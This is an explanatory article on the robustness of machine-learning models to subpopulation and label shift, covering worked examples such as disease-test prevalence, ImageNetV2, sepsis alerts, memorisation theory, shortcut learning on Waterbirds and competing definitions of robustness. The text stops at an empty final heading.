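# Robustness of machine-learning models to changes in how often kinds of examples occur

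## What it means for the frequency of examples to change

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to examples. A spam filter learns from emails that people have marked as spam or legitimate, and a diagnostic model learns from scans that doctors have labelled. Some kinds of example are more common than others in these collections, and the proportions are often different where the model is used. Spam may make up a far smaller share of the emails a filter receives than of those it was trained on, and a diagnostic model may be used in a clinic where far fewer of the patients are sick. A frequency shift is a change in these proportions while each kind of example stays the same. It can make a model unreliable even though the individual emails or scans look no different from earlier ones.

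### Training, testing and the fixed distribution

The training data are the examples used to fit the model. Engineers set aside other examples as test data and count the model's errors on those, because a model could score perfectly on its training data by memorising them. Generalisation is the model's performance on examples outside the training data.

The classical theory of why generalisation happens rests on an assumption about where examples come from. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, described learning through three components. A generator draws inputs x independently of one another from a probability distribution P(x), which is fixed but unknown. A supervisor attaches a label y to each input according to a second distribution, P(y|x), also fixed. A learning machine then chooses one function f from a given set. A loss L scores each prediction, for instance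 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one, and the quantity to make small is the risk, the average loss over the whole distribution:

$$R(f)=\int L(y,f(x))\,dP(x,y)$$

Nobody knows P, so nobody can compute this. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is still the standard way to train a model, replaces the risk with the average loss over the n training examples and picks the function that makes that average smallest:

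$$R_{\text{emp}}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(y_i,f(x_i))$$

The replacement is sound if, as n grows, the empirical risk approaches the true risk for all the functions in the set at once. How fast it does so depends on the number of examples relative to the flexibility of the set. Vapnik's example was reading handwritten and printed digits from United States mail. A neural network trained by ERM on 9,709 digits misread 5.1% of 2,007 test digits, while people misread about 2.5%.

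That guarantee holds only for the distribution that produced the training examples. The network would have a higher error rate at a post office whose mail contained many more of the digits it confuses. Neither the theory nor the test set would reveal this in advance, because the test digits came from the same database as the training digits. Storkey writes in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2008) that textbook methods assume either that the conditions of training and use match or that a mismatch makes no difference.

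### Groups and their proportions

To describe a mismatch of proportions precisely, one divides the examples into groups. A group can be a class, a type of patient, or a combination such as one class on one background. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, write both distributions as mixtures of the same groups:

$$P_{\text{train}}=\sum_g \alpha_g P_g,\qquad P_{\text{use}}=\sum_g \beta_g P_g$$

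Here P_g is the distribution of examples within group g, α_g is that group's share of the training data, and β_g is its share of the data the model is used on. The α's add up to one, as do the β's. In a frequency shift, the α's and β's differ but every P_g stays the same. Much of the literature calls this subpopulation shift. Storkey had earlier described the closely related "source component shift", in which the contributing components change in strength. Distribution shift is the broader term for any difference between P_train and P_use.

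In real datasets, some groups can be far more common than others. Waterbirds, a widely used set of bird photographs, has four groups, one for each combination of two bird classes and two kinds of background. Yang and colleagues report that the largest group supplies 3,498 of the 4,795 training images and the smallest supplies 56. In one of their chest X-ray datasets, drawn from several hospitals, the largest group makes up 88.5% of the training images and the smallest 0.2%.

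The mixture notation makes it easy to work out what happens to a finished model when the shares move. If each P_g is fixed, then so is the model's risk R_g on each group, and only the weights in the average change:

$$R_{\text{use}}(f)-R_{\text{train}}(f)=\sum_g(\beta_g-\alpha_g)\,R_g(f)$$

A model that is 97% accurate on a group making up 95% of the data and 60% accurate on the other 5% has an average accuracy of 0.95 × 97 + 0.05 × 60, or about 95.2%. If the two groups are equally common in use, the average falls to 78.5%, though neither the model nor any example has changed. With two groups, the drop is the change in the rare group's share (45 percentage points) times the gap in accuracy between the groups (37 points), or about 16.7 points. The average falls below 90% once the rare group exceeds about 19% of the data, and it reaches 60% if only the rare group remains. This 60% is the worst-group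 accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, and it is the lowest average that any mixture of the two groups can produce.

Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, prove the version for any number of groups. The risk changes by at most the distance between the two sets of shares (half the sum of the absolute differences) times the gap between the highest and lowest group risks, so both factors have to be large for the harm to be large. A model that was 95.2% accurate on each group would have the same average on the original test data as the model above, but would keep that average under every mixture. The direction of the change also matters, because the average of the model above would have risen if the rare group had become even rarer.

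All of this assumes the model is fixed. Proportions in the training data also help determine which model ERM produces, and so the size of the gap between groups.

### Label shift, covariate shift and concept shift

An older classification uses only the input x and the label y, without groups. Their joint distribution factors as either P(x)P(y|x) or P(y)P(x|y), and in each category of the classification, one factor changes while another stays fixed.

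Label shift is a change in how often each class occurs, P(y), while the distribution of examples within each class, P(x|y), stays the same. In *Machine Learning Q and AI*, Raschka gives the example of a spam filter trained on a collection that is half spam and then used where only 10% of messages are spam. The spam messages look the same as before but make up a smaller share of the total.

Covariate shift is a change in how often each input occurs, P(x), while the probability of each label given the input, P(y|x), stays the same. Storkey imagines a model that predicts lung cancer within five years from a person's recent smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people have each habit, but not the risk for someone whose habits stay the same.

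Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and labels. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of names for soft drinks, which vary across the United States. The correct label for the same drink can therefore differ by region.

*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) collects published definitions of covariate shift, some of which require P(y|x) to stay fixed and one of which requires it to change. The paper proposes using "covariate shift" for problems where the input causes the label, as smoking causes cancer, and label shift (which it calls "prior probability shift") for problems where the label causes the input, as a disease causes its symptoms.

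Label shift is a frequency shift in which the groups are the classes. Covariate shift is also a frequency shift if each distinct input counts as its own group and no new inputs appear. Concept shift is not, because it changes what the groups contain. Some frequency shifts fit none of these three definitions. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) illustrates this with training photographs that show cows mostly on grass and camels mostly in the desert. If cows on sand become common, photographs of cows look different on average, so P(x|y) changes and this is not label shift. A blurred animal on sand, which used to be almost certainly a camel, may now be a cow, so P(y|x) changes too and this is not covariate shift. The distribution of photographs within each of the four combinations of animal and background stays the same, but an analyst who recorded only images and labels could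 easily mistake this for concept shift.

### New proportions and new inputs

The support of a distribution is the set of examples that have non-zero probability under it. A frequency shift changes probabilities within the support of the training distribution. Encountering examples that had no chance of appearing in training is a different problem, but published examples often fail to distinguish the two. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night as a case of covariate shift. This would be a large frequency shift if a twentieth of the training images had been taken at night, but if none were, the night images lie outside the support. *Dive into Deep Learning* also uses the term covariate shift for a classifier of cats and dogs that is trained on photographs and then applied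 to cartoons, which likewise lie outside the support if none were in the training data.

The distinction matters because it affects what a learner can achieve in principle. In *Dataset Shift*, a lecture on machine learning for health care, Kellis states the theorem that if every input that can occur in use could also occur in training, and P(y|x) is the same in both, then a learner with unlimited training data can reach the lowest error that any predictor could achieve in use. If some inputs can occur in use but not in training, success is in general impossible even with infinite data, because two models can agree on every input in the training distribution and disagree on the new ones, and the data give no reason to prefer either. In the mixture notation, such inputs form a group with α_g = 0 and β_g > 0. Their importance weight, which is an example's probability in use divided by its probability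 in training, would have to be infinite.

Dive into Deep Learning describes a start-up that had a similar problem while developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the students from the patients almost perfectly using age, hormone levels, diet and many other differences unrelated to the disease. Healthy older men, the group the test most needed to recognise, were almost absent from the data, and changing the proportions of the existing samples could not have added them.

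Yang and colleagues list four basic types of subpopulation shift: spurious correlation, attribute imbalance, class imbalance and the appearance of unseen attributes. Under the definitions used here, the first three are frequency shifts and the last is a change of support. This distinction is less sharp in practice. The smallest Waterbirds group has 56 photographs, which puts it inside the support, but 56 is far from the unlimited data that the theorem assumes.

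### A disease test at two prevalences

Proportions often change because of how people collect data rather than because the world has changed. In one of Storkey's examples, a survey in a railway station reaches more leisure travellers than hurried commuters. Engineers also balance datasets on purpose, for example by including the same number of images for each of a thousand categories, even though those categories are not equally common in the world's photographs.

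Medical studies routinely change how often kinds of examples occur. A study that recruits one healthy person for every patient fixes the prevalence, the share of participants who have the disease, at 50%. *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data* warns that the predictive values from such a study usually do not apply to the population in which doctors will use the test.

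A worked case shows how badly they can fail to carry over. Let a test have 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of the people who have the disease, and 90% specificity, meaning that it clears 90% of those who do not. If π is the prevalence, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{0.9\,\pi}{0.9\,\pi+0.1\,(1-\pi)}$$

For 10,000 people the counts are these:

| | Prevalence 50% | Prevalence 2% |
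|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 5,000 | 200 |
| Correct alarms | 4,500 | 180 |
| False alarms | 500 | 980 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 90% | 15.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |

This is pure label shift. The test still flags nine tenths of sick people and a tenth of healthy people, but there are now 49 healthy people for every sick one, so most of the people it flags are healthy. A positive result that could be trusted in the study is wrong more than five times in six in the clinic.

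In the last row of the table, the test is equally accurate on the sick and on the healthy, so the gap between the groups is zero, and the rule from the two-group example correctly predicts no change in average accuracy. However, the probability that someone who tests positive is actually sick has changed, and someone who monitored only the error rate would not notice. The old rule for raising an alarm is also no longer sensible if the aim is accuracy, since at 2% prevalence calling everybody healthy would be right 98% of the time, even though it would miss every sick person.

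The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay constant when prevalence changes. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats this as a reasonable working assumption, but notes that features of the study and the population can make them vary with prevalence. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on computer-aided detection of early neoplasia in Barrett's oesophagus, describes changed prevalence as clinically important and insufficiently addressed by common ways of developing models.

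### Four remedies and three disputes

Researchers have proposed four remedies. The first is to estimate the new frequencies and correct the model, or its training, to match them. The second is to train a single model to perform well under any mixture of examples in a chosen set, without predicting which mixture will occur. The third is to change the training data instead of the training objective, by collecting a broader range of examples and improving their proportions, as in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026). The fourth is to monitor the deployed model and adapt it as frequencies drift.

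Researchers disagree about whether giving rare examples more weight changes what a large neural network learns, since such a network may fit every training example whatever the weights. They also disagree about whether larger models and larger datasets remove the dependence on how often something occurred in training. It is an open question how many of the shifts that deployed models encounter are changes in frequency alone.

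## How a change of frequency degrades a trained model

When the proportions of different kinds of examples change after a model is trained, its average accuracy changes too, and decision thresholds chosen for the old class frequencies become wrong. Other problems arise during training, when the model learns rare kinds of examples poorly and unbalanced proportions lead it to rely on shortcuts, which are features that predict the label only because of the proportions in the training data.

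### The average moves because the mix moves

In the earlier two-group example, a fixed model's average accuracy fell because the mix of groups changed. An attempt to copy the ImageNet test set shows that this can happen even when researchers try to keep the proportions constant.

ImageNet, one of the most widely used benchmarks for image classifiers in the 2010s, is a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Its makers gathered candidate images from sites such as Flickr and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick out the ones that showed the right object. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated this procedure in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* to build a new test set, ImageNetV2. They searched Flickr for photographs uploaded in a similar period and showed workers grids of 48 candidates for a class. At least ten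 workers judged each image. An image's selection frequency is the fraction of those workers who picked it as an example of the class, so it tends to be high for clear photographs and low for confusing ones.

The researchers assembled three test sets, each with ten images per class, from one pool of candidates and removed wrongly labelled images by hand. They compared existing models' accuracy on each set with their accuracy on ImageNet's original validation images, which had an average selection frequency of 0.71.

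| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original images' selection frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest selection frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Every row used the same models, and all the images came from Flickr with correct labels, but average accuracy varied by about 14 points depending on the rule used to choose the images. That is roughly the difference between the best and worst convolutional networks in the study, excluding the oldest designs.

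In the first row, the best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, although the new images were supposed to be as easy as the originals. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder in some way that matching had failed to control. If years of tuning against the same test images had inflated the original scores, the newest models should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than older ones, and the ranking of models hardly changed.

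Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the drop to noise in the matching. Ten workers give only a rough measurement of how recognisable an image is. Most Flickr candidates are harder to recognise than ImageNet's images, which had already passed a selection. If a Flickr photograph and an ImageNet photograph both score 0.75, the Flickr one is therefore more likely to be a harder image rated by generous workers, and the ImageNet one is more likely to be an easier image rated by strict workers. Matching them by score puts too many hard images into the new set.

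A simple model gives the size of the effect. Let the true selection frequency s follow a Beta(a+1, b) distribution for ImageNet images and a Beta(a, b) distribution, which leans lower, for Flickr candidates. If n workers judge each image, the matched set has the distribution

$$p_{\text{matched}}(s)=\frac{n}{n+a+b}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}}(s)+\frac{a+b}{n+a+b}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}(s)$$

With a = b = 2 and ten workers, 29% of the matched set follows the harder Flickr distribution, and the error would disappear only with an unlimited number of workers.

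Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, which were meant to match them. Reweighting the new images to match the originals using these better measurements cut the accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. A standard correction for the remaining noise reduced it to 4.6 points, and a fitted statistical model of the noise reduced it to 3.6, give or take 1.5. In the original study's data, the drop was also larger when the measurements were noisier, at 14 points with five workers per image compared with 12 points with ten.

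If each level of selection frequency counts as a group, then about 8.1 of the 11.7 points are due solely to the change in how often each group occurs. The other 3.6 could come from changes within the groups or from tuning on the old test images. They could also include more of the same bias, since the statistical model doesn't account for some workers being stricter than others. Selection frequency is also an imperfect measure of how difficult an image is for a machine. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that accuracy was generally, but not always, higher for classes with higher selection frequencies. For example, people can easily confirm that a crowded photograph contains a particular object, but a model may have trouble labeling the same photograph.

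### Thresholds chosen for the old class frequencies

Many classifiers output a probability, and a separate rule turns that number into a decision. A hospital might treat every patient whose risk of a disease exceeds 10%. Suppose the model's probability s is exactly right at the training prevalence π, and that label shift then changes the prevalence to π′. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a patient with input x is sick become

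$$\frac{P_{\text{use}}(\text{sick}\mid x)}{P_{\text{use}}(\text{healthy}\mid x)}=\frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

If prevalence falls from 20% to 5%, the last factor is about 0.21, and a patient whom the model scores at 10% has a real risk of only 2.3%. A real risk of 10% now corresponds to a score of 34.5%, so the hospital treats everyone who scores between 10% and 34.5% even though their risk is below its 10% threshold. If prevalence instead rises from 5% to 20%, the factor is 4.75, and patients who score between 2.3% and 10% go untreated despite real risks of 10% to 34.5%.

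In both cases the model ranks patients as well as before, because the change in frequency multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor. A monitoring team that tracked only ranking quality would therefore see no deterioration. Sensitivity and specificity also stay the same at a fixed threshold, as with the disease test at two prevalences.

Because label shift alone does not change the error rate within each class at a fixed threshold, those rates can show whether it could fully explain a real decline. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in intensive-care patients. The model was trained on records from 2008–2010 and applied to patients admitted in 2017–2019, with an alarm threshold of 10% risk. For every 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, it missed one more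 case and raised seven more false alarms than expected from its performance in the earlier period. Both error rates therefore rose, by about one in 11 among patients with sepsis and seven in 89 among the rest, so the patients within at least one class must have changed too. The mix of illnesses may have shifted, which would still be a frequency shift among finer groups, or the relation between measurements and sepsis may have changed.

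The Epic Sepsis Model is a widely used system that alerts staff to hospital patients who may be developing sepsis. The University of Michigan paused the model's alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* describes dataset shift, in this case a change in the mix of patients, as a possible cause. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* briefly describes a sepsis alert withdrawn during the pandemic, and attributes the withdrawal to the system's failure to adapt to changing patient demographics.

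The more cautious account is easier to defend because several changes would have produced more alerts. More than a quarter of patients in hospital with COVID-19 in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died. If more patients were developing sepsis, a model with unchanged sensitivity and specificity would have raised more alarms, and a larger share of them would have been correct. If COVID-19 instead produced vital signs like those of sepsis in patients who did not have it, the false-alarm rate would have risen. Data collected before the pandemic also contained no COVID-19 cases, so some of these patients may have fallen outside the support of the training distribution. Telling these explanations apart would require counts of confirmed sepsis among patients with and without alerts, which cannot be inferred from the decision to pause the system.

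Poor performance in ordinary hospital use is similarly hard to attribute to a single cause. *From Integrated Care to Learning Systems* cites an external evaluation in which a widely deployed proprietary sepsis model raised many false alarms and performed much worse than its developer had claimed. The review attributes the gap to differences between the patients in development and those in deployment, but an over-optimistic evaluation by the developer could also explain it.

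### Rare kinds of example are learned poorly

So far the model has been fixed, but the training proportions also affect how accurate it is on each group. The simplest reason is a lack of examples. If a kind of example occurs with frequency 1/n, a training set of n examples has about a 37% chance of containing none of that kind and about the same chance of containing exactly one.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, asked what a learner should do with such single examples. Deep networks typically fit 95–100% of their training examples, including outliers and mislabelled ones, even on tasks where their test accuracy is only 50–80%. According to classical theory, a learner should not fit such outliers and errors, because doing so makes the model more complicated without revealing any general pattern. But Feldman argued that fitting them is necessary for near-optimal accuracy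 when the data have a long tail, meaning many kinds of example that are each rare but together make up a substantial share of the data. For instance, photographs of birds show many species, close up, in foliage or against the sky, and some of these combinations hardly ever occur.

The argument needs a definition of memorisation. For a learning algorithm A, a training set S and its i-th example (x_i, y_i), Feldman defines

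$$\text{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S\setminus i)}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

where h is the trained model and S∖i is the training set without that example. The value is near one if the model gets the example right when it is in the training set and wrong when it is not. A typical photograph of a common bird scores near zero, because the other photographs are enough to classify it.

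Suppose that a subpopulation supplied exactly one of the n training examples. If its true frequency is around 1/n, similar examples will occur in use often enough to matter, and memorising the label raises accuracy by about 1/n. If the subpopulation is so rare that it will almost never recur, memorising the label barely changes accuracy. One example is not enough to distinguish these cases, so the learner has to memorise the labels in both to avoid losing the useful ones.

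Feldman's theorem makes this quantitative in a stripped-down setting, where each subpopulation is a single point and the learner knows the general distribution of frequencies but not which point has which. The expected error of any algorithm A then satisfies

$$\text{err}(A)\ \ge\ \text{opt}+\tau_1\cdot\mathbb{E}[\text{number of singletons that } A \text{ gets wrong}]$$

$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

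Here opt is the lowest error any algorithm could achieve, and a singleton is a point that appears once in the training set. The quantity τ₁ is the expected true frequency of a point, given that it appeared once in n draws. The expectations in its formula are over the possible frequencies α of a point. Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 training examples and 50,000 points, with the i-th most common point having a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then singletons, and each one the model gets wrong adds about 0.47/n to the error. The optimal error is about 15% with ten equally common classes, and a learner that fails to fit the singletons has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

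The theorem assumes that the data in use follow the training distribution, so it weights each mistake on a rare subpopulation by that subpopulation's tiny frequency in training. If the frequency rises, the same mistake can add much more to the error rate. In the example above, getting a singleton wrong adds about 0.001 percentage points on average. If that subpopulation grows to 1% of the data in use, the same mistake adds one percentage point.

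Methods that limit memorisation should therefore harm rare groups most. One such method is differentially private training, which restricts how much any single example can influence the model. Feldman cites results in which it lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. Feldman also cites work in which it lowered accuracy more for rarer subgroups than for common ones.

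Later experiments have mostly supported the theory. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang estimated memorisation scores on several image datasets and found that removing the memorised examples from training lowered test accuracy significantly. They also found many pairs of unusual, similar-looking images, one in the training set and one in the test set, where removing the training image made the model much less accurate on the test image. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) tested the theory on language tasks, and a 2025 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, counts those results as further confirmation. The survey also warns that memorising can hurt when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how closely the theoretical settings resemble typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025)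 suggests that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

Leaving an example out of the training data hurts a model more when the remaining data give less information about the example's label. The theorem's setting fits best when they give no information about the label, as with some rare facts in a language model's training text. A model may not need to memorise a rare bird that resembles common ones.

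### Skewed proportions and shortcuts

When camels mostly appear on sand and cows on grass, ERM often produces a model that relies on the background and can therefore misclassify a camel on grass. Scarcity does not explain this error, because the model could have recognised the camel by its shape. The usual explanations were that shape is only partly informative or that background is easier to learn. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, showed that the failure occurs even when neither is true. They studied tasks in which one set of features, like shape, determines the label perfectly through a simple linear rule, while another feature, like background, takes two values and only tends to agree with the label.

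Nagarajan and colleagues first analyze a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If the weight on the background, w_sp, were 0, the classifier would ignore the background and make no errors. They found two reasons why training does not produce this classifier, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

Geometric skew concerns the max-margin classifier, the one with the smallest weights that still puts every training example on the correct side of the boundary by a margin of at least 1. Training by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in small steps that lower the loss, approaches this classifier in the long run on data that a linear rule can separate. In experiments on digits and on small photographs, the weights needed to separate the classes by shape alone grew with the number of training examples, probably because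 larger samples include harder cases. Separating all the animals by shape therefore takes large weights, while separating only the few on the unusual background takes much smaller ones. The cheapest solution uses background to deal with the majority and a small amount of shape information to deal with the exceptions. If ‖w_min‖ is the size of the shape weights needed for the minority alone, ‖w_all‖ is the size needed for everyone, and the background feature takes the values −1 and +1, then

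$$1-2\sqrt{r}\ \le\ w_{\text{sp}}\ \le\ \frac{1}{r}-1,\qquad r=\frac{\lVert w_{\min}\rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert}$$

Switching an animal to the opposite background lowers its margin by 2w_sp. An animal with a margin of 1 is therefore misclassified after the switch if w_sp exceeds 0.5. The lower bound guarantees this when r is below 1/16. As the minority grows and r approaches 1, the upper bound forces w_sp towards zero.

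Statistical skew arises because training stops after a finite time. In data with only one shape value per class, the max-margin classifier ignores background. At the start of training, the loss is about equal on all examples, and the first step moves each weight in proportion to how well its feature agrees with the label on average. If background agrees with the label in a fraction p of the examples, its weight moves by an amount proportional to 2p − 1. With p = 0.95 and features of equal size, the background weight after one step is 0.9 times the shape weight. Later steps reduce this ratio, but they shrink as the loss falls. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the relative influence of background declines only as 1/ln t, where t is the training time. Halving that influence requires squaring t, for example from a thousand units to a million. The decline is also slower when p is larger.

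They isolated this effect in neural networks by changing only how often examples occurred. The control dataset contained every image twice, once with a spurious feature that matched the label and once with the opposite feature. In the other dataset, they duplicated the matching images until these outnumbered the rest ten to one. Copying existing points leaves the geometry unchanged, so any difference had to come from the frequencies. The networks trained on the duplicated data relied more on the spurious feature, with both digits and small photographs.

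A skew can lower accuracy even when the rare attribute has no obvious connection to the label. In another experiment, most training photographs of cats and dogs had a bluish tint and a few had a greenish one, with no correlation between tint and animal. Accuracy fell by at least 20 points when every test image was greenish. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute this to a hidden correlation between the animal and the difference between colour channels, which someone balancing the dataset by eye would find very hard to notice.

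The theorems cover linear models on deliberately easy tasks. Nagarajan and colleagues expect deep networks on realistic data to fail in additional ways. The duplication experiment is the strongest evidence that proportions alone can change what a network learns, because both conditions used the same distinct images.

### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset to measure reliance on background. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of oceans and lakes or of forests. The model has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each class appears on the matching background, which gives these four groups:

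| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | about 1,060 | 56 |
| Landbirds | about 180 | 3,498 |

Sagawa and colleagues used ERM to train a ResNet-50, a standard image network, until it classified every training image correctly. On test images it was 97.3% accurate on average and 60.0% accurate on the worst group. The test set has as many birds of each class on land as on water, so that the rare groups are large enough to measure. The researchers therefore computed the average by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training data. If the worst group is waterbirds on land, its errors lower the average by less than half a percentage point, because its 56 training images make up only 1.2% of the training data.

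The same pattern appeared on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, where the task was to recognise blond hair. Average accuracy was 94.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. The smallest group, blond men, had 1,387 training images, which was evidently not enough when they made up less than 1% of the data.

A model that had fitted all the rare training images still failed on many new ones, so memorising was not enough. Memorising did seem to help on Waterbirds, however. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ERM training after one pass through the data, the network correctly classified only 7.1% of the worst group's training images and 6.7% of its test images. A strong penalty on large weights, which also prevents the network from fitting everything, gave 35.7% in training and 21.3% in testing. Both test accuracies are far below the 60.0% of the network that fitted every training image, which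 is consistent with Feldman's argument. The advantage was smaller on CelebA, and early stopping barely changed ERM's worst-group accuracy on a language task. Sagawa and colleagues' own remedy, group DRO, trains on the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss.

*Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports that a model trained with ERM on Waterbirds is 98.1% accurate at the training proportions, 88.1% accurate when all four groups are equally common, and 70.7% accurate on the worst group. The worst-group figure is more than ten points above Sagawa and colleagues' result for nominally the same method, so small differences between methods on this benchmark deserve little weight.

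Worst-group accuracy is a lower limit on a model's accuracy only when the proportions of the chosen groups change and the mix of examples within each group stays the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds without changing how the four groups were defined. Most of the existing methods tested lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy, and one that had been slightly ahead on the original data fell by about 34.7%. Each group is a mixture of species, and the minority group's 56 photographs cannot include many examples of every species.

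## Whether generalisation is part of robustness

The network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds did very well on new photographs with the same proportions as the training data, but badly on its worst group. Some researchers would say it generalises well but is not robust. Others use "generalisation" for performance on any new data, including data with different proportions, and would say it fails to generalise. The choice of words matters in practice because an engineer who has to show that a model is robust needs to know whether a high score on an ordinary test set counts as evidence.

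### Definitions that include generalisation

The broadest definitions treat robustness and generalisation as synonyms. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (2023) defines "robustness or generalizability" as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance in a variety of circumstances. It takes this definition from ISO/IEC TS 5723, an international technical specification on trustworthiness. A change in the proportions of different kinds of examples is one such circumstance, but the definition doesn't specify which circumstances to test or how large a drop in performance is acceptable. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act instead lists accuracy and robustness as separate requirements for high-risk systems. It links robustness to resilience against errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, but doesn't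 specify whether a change in these proportions counts as an inconsistency.

Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *A.I. Robustness*, surveyed how researchers use the terms, analysing 560 papers and summarising 380 of them. Their list of the "shades" of robustness includes adversarial robustness (to changes that an attacker designs), natural robustness (to changes such as noise in poor light) and generalisation. They found that researchers use "generalisation" to mean either performance on unseen test scenarios or how close the test error is to the training error. Under the second meaning, a model that is 60% accurate on both training and test data generalises perfectly.

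The survey gives another general definition of robustness, as the insensitivity of a model's performance to miscalculations of its parameters. This definition does not cover a frequency shift, which changes the data, not the parameters. The survey is good evidence that researchers use "robustness" and "generalisation" together, but it contains no argument that they mean the same thing.

### Target, modifier, domain and tolerance

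Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that robustness is a separate concept, and that a claim of robustness is incomplete until it specifies four things. The target is what should stay stable, such as a model's accuracy in use. The modifier is what changes, such as the distribution of the data. The domain is the set of changes under consideration, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. If T is the target, M the modifier, D the domain and θ the tolerance, then T is robust to M when

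$$d\big(T,\;T\mid do(M)=m\big)\le\theta\qquad\text{for every } m\in D$$

Here d measures the distance between two values of the target, and do(M) = m means that someone sets the modifier to m. The change can be hypothetical. It is enough that the target would stay stable if someone made the change.

In the earlier two-group example, a model was 97% accurate on a common group and 60% accurate on a rare one that made up 5% of the data. Let the target be average accuracy A and the modifier be the rare group's share β. Then

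$$|A(\beta)-A(0.05)|=0.37\,|\beta-0.05|$$

When the rare group's share of the data rises to 50%, accuracy changes by 16.7 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, the model is robust as long as that share stays below 18.5%, and with a tolerance of 10 points the limit is about 32%. If the domain includes every possible mixture, the tolerance must be at least about 35 points. Whether the model is robust therefore depends on the tolerance and the largest share considered, both of which the person making the claim has to choose.

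Robustness depends just as much on the choice of target. The earlier disease test is perfectly robust to the change in prevalence if the target is average accuracy, but not at all robust if it is the share of alarms that are right.

Every value in the domain counts equally, however unlikely it is. Freiesleben and Grote contrast this with uncertainty quantification, which weights scenarios by their probability. A single extreme mixture can make a model non-robust even if the model's expected loss of accuracy is tiny. They argue that equal weighting suits the evaluation of whole models, since people can rarely assign sensible probabilities to future distributions.

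The modifier is easy to misidentify. Freiesleben and Grote illustrate label shift with a model that predicts COVID-19 from the symptoms of 2020 and is then used in 2022, when dry cough and loss of smell had become less typical of the disease. In this example, the distribution of symptoms among infected people changes, so it isn't label shift as defined here, and correcting for a new prevalence would not fix the model.

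Freiesleben and Grote argue that robustness is independent of generalisation. They start with i.i.d. generalisation, which is performance on new examples drawn independently from the training distribution. This describes a static environment, whereas robustness concerns changes. "Generalisation" could also include performance on other distributions, but they object that this usage doesn't specify which distributions count, how large a drop is acceptable or whether the model must also do well on the original data. It also covers only performance, whereas people may want a model's individual predictions or the explanations of its decisions to be robust.

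The first of these objections is weaker than it looks, because anyone could attach a domain and a tolerance to out-of-distribution generalisation. For accuracy in use, this would give the same result as Freiesleben and Grote's definition. Their framework also treats i.i.d. generalisation as a related case, in which the modifier is which examples happened to be drawn. If a model does well on its test set but then fails under similar conditions because the sample was unrepresentative, they describe it as not robust to the sampling of the test data. The framework's main value is that people who use it must state the domain and the tolerance, whether they call the property robustness or generalisation.

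### Stability without accuracy

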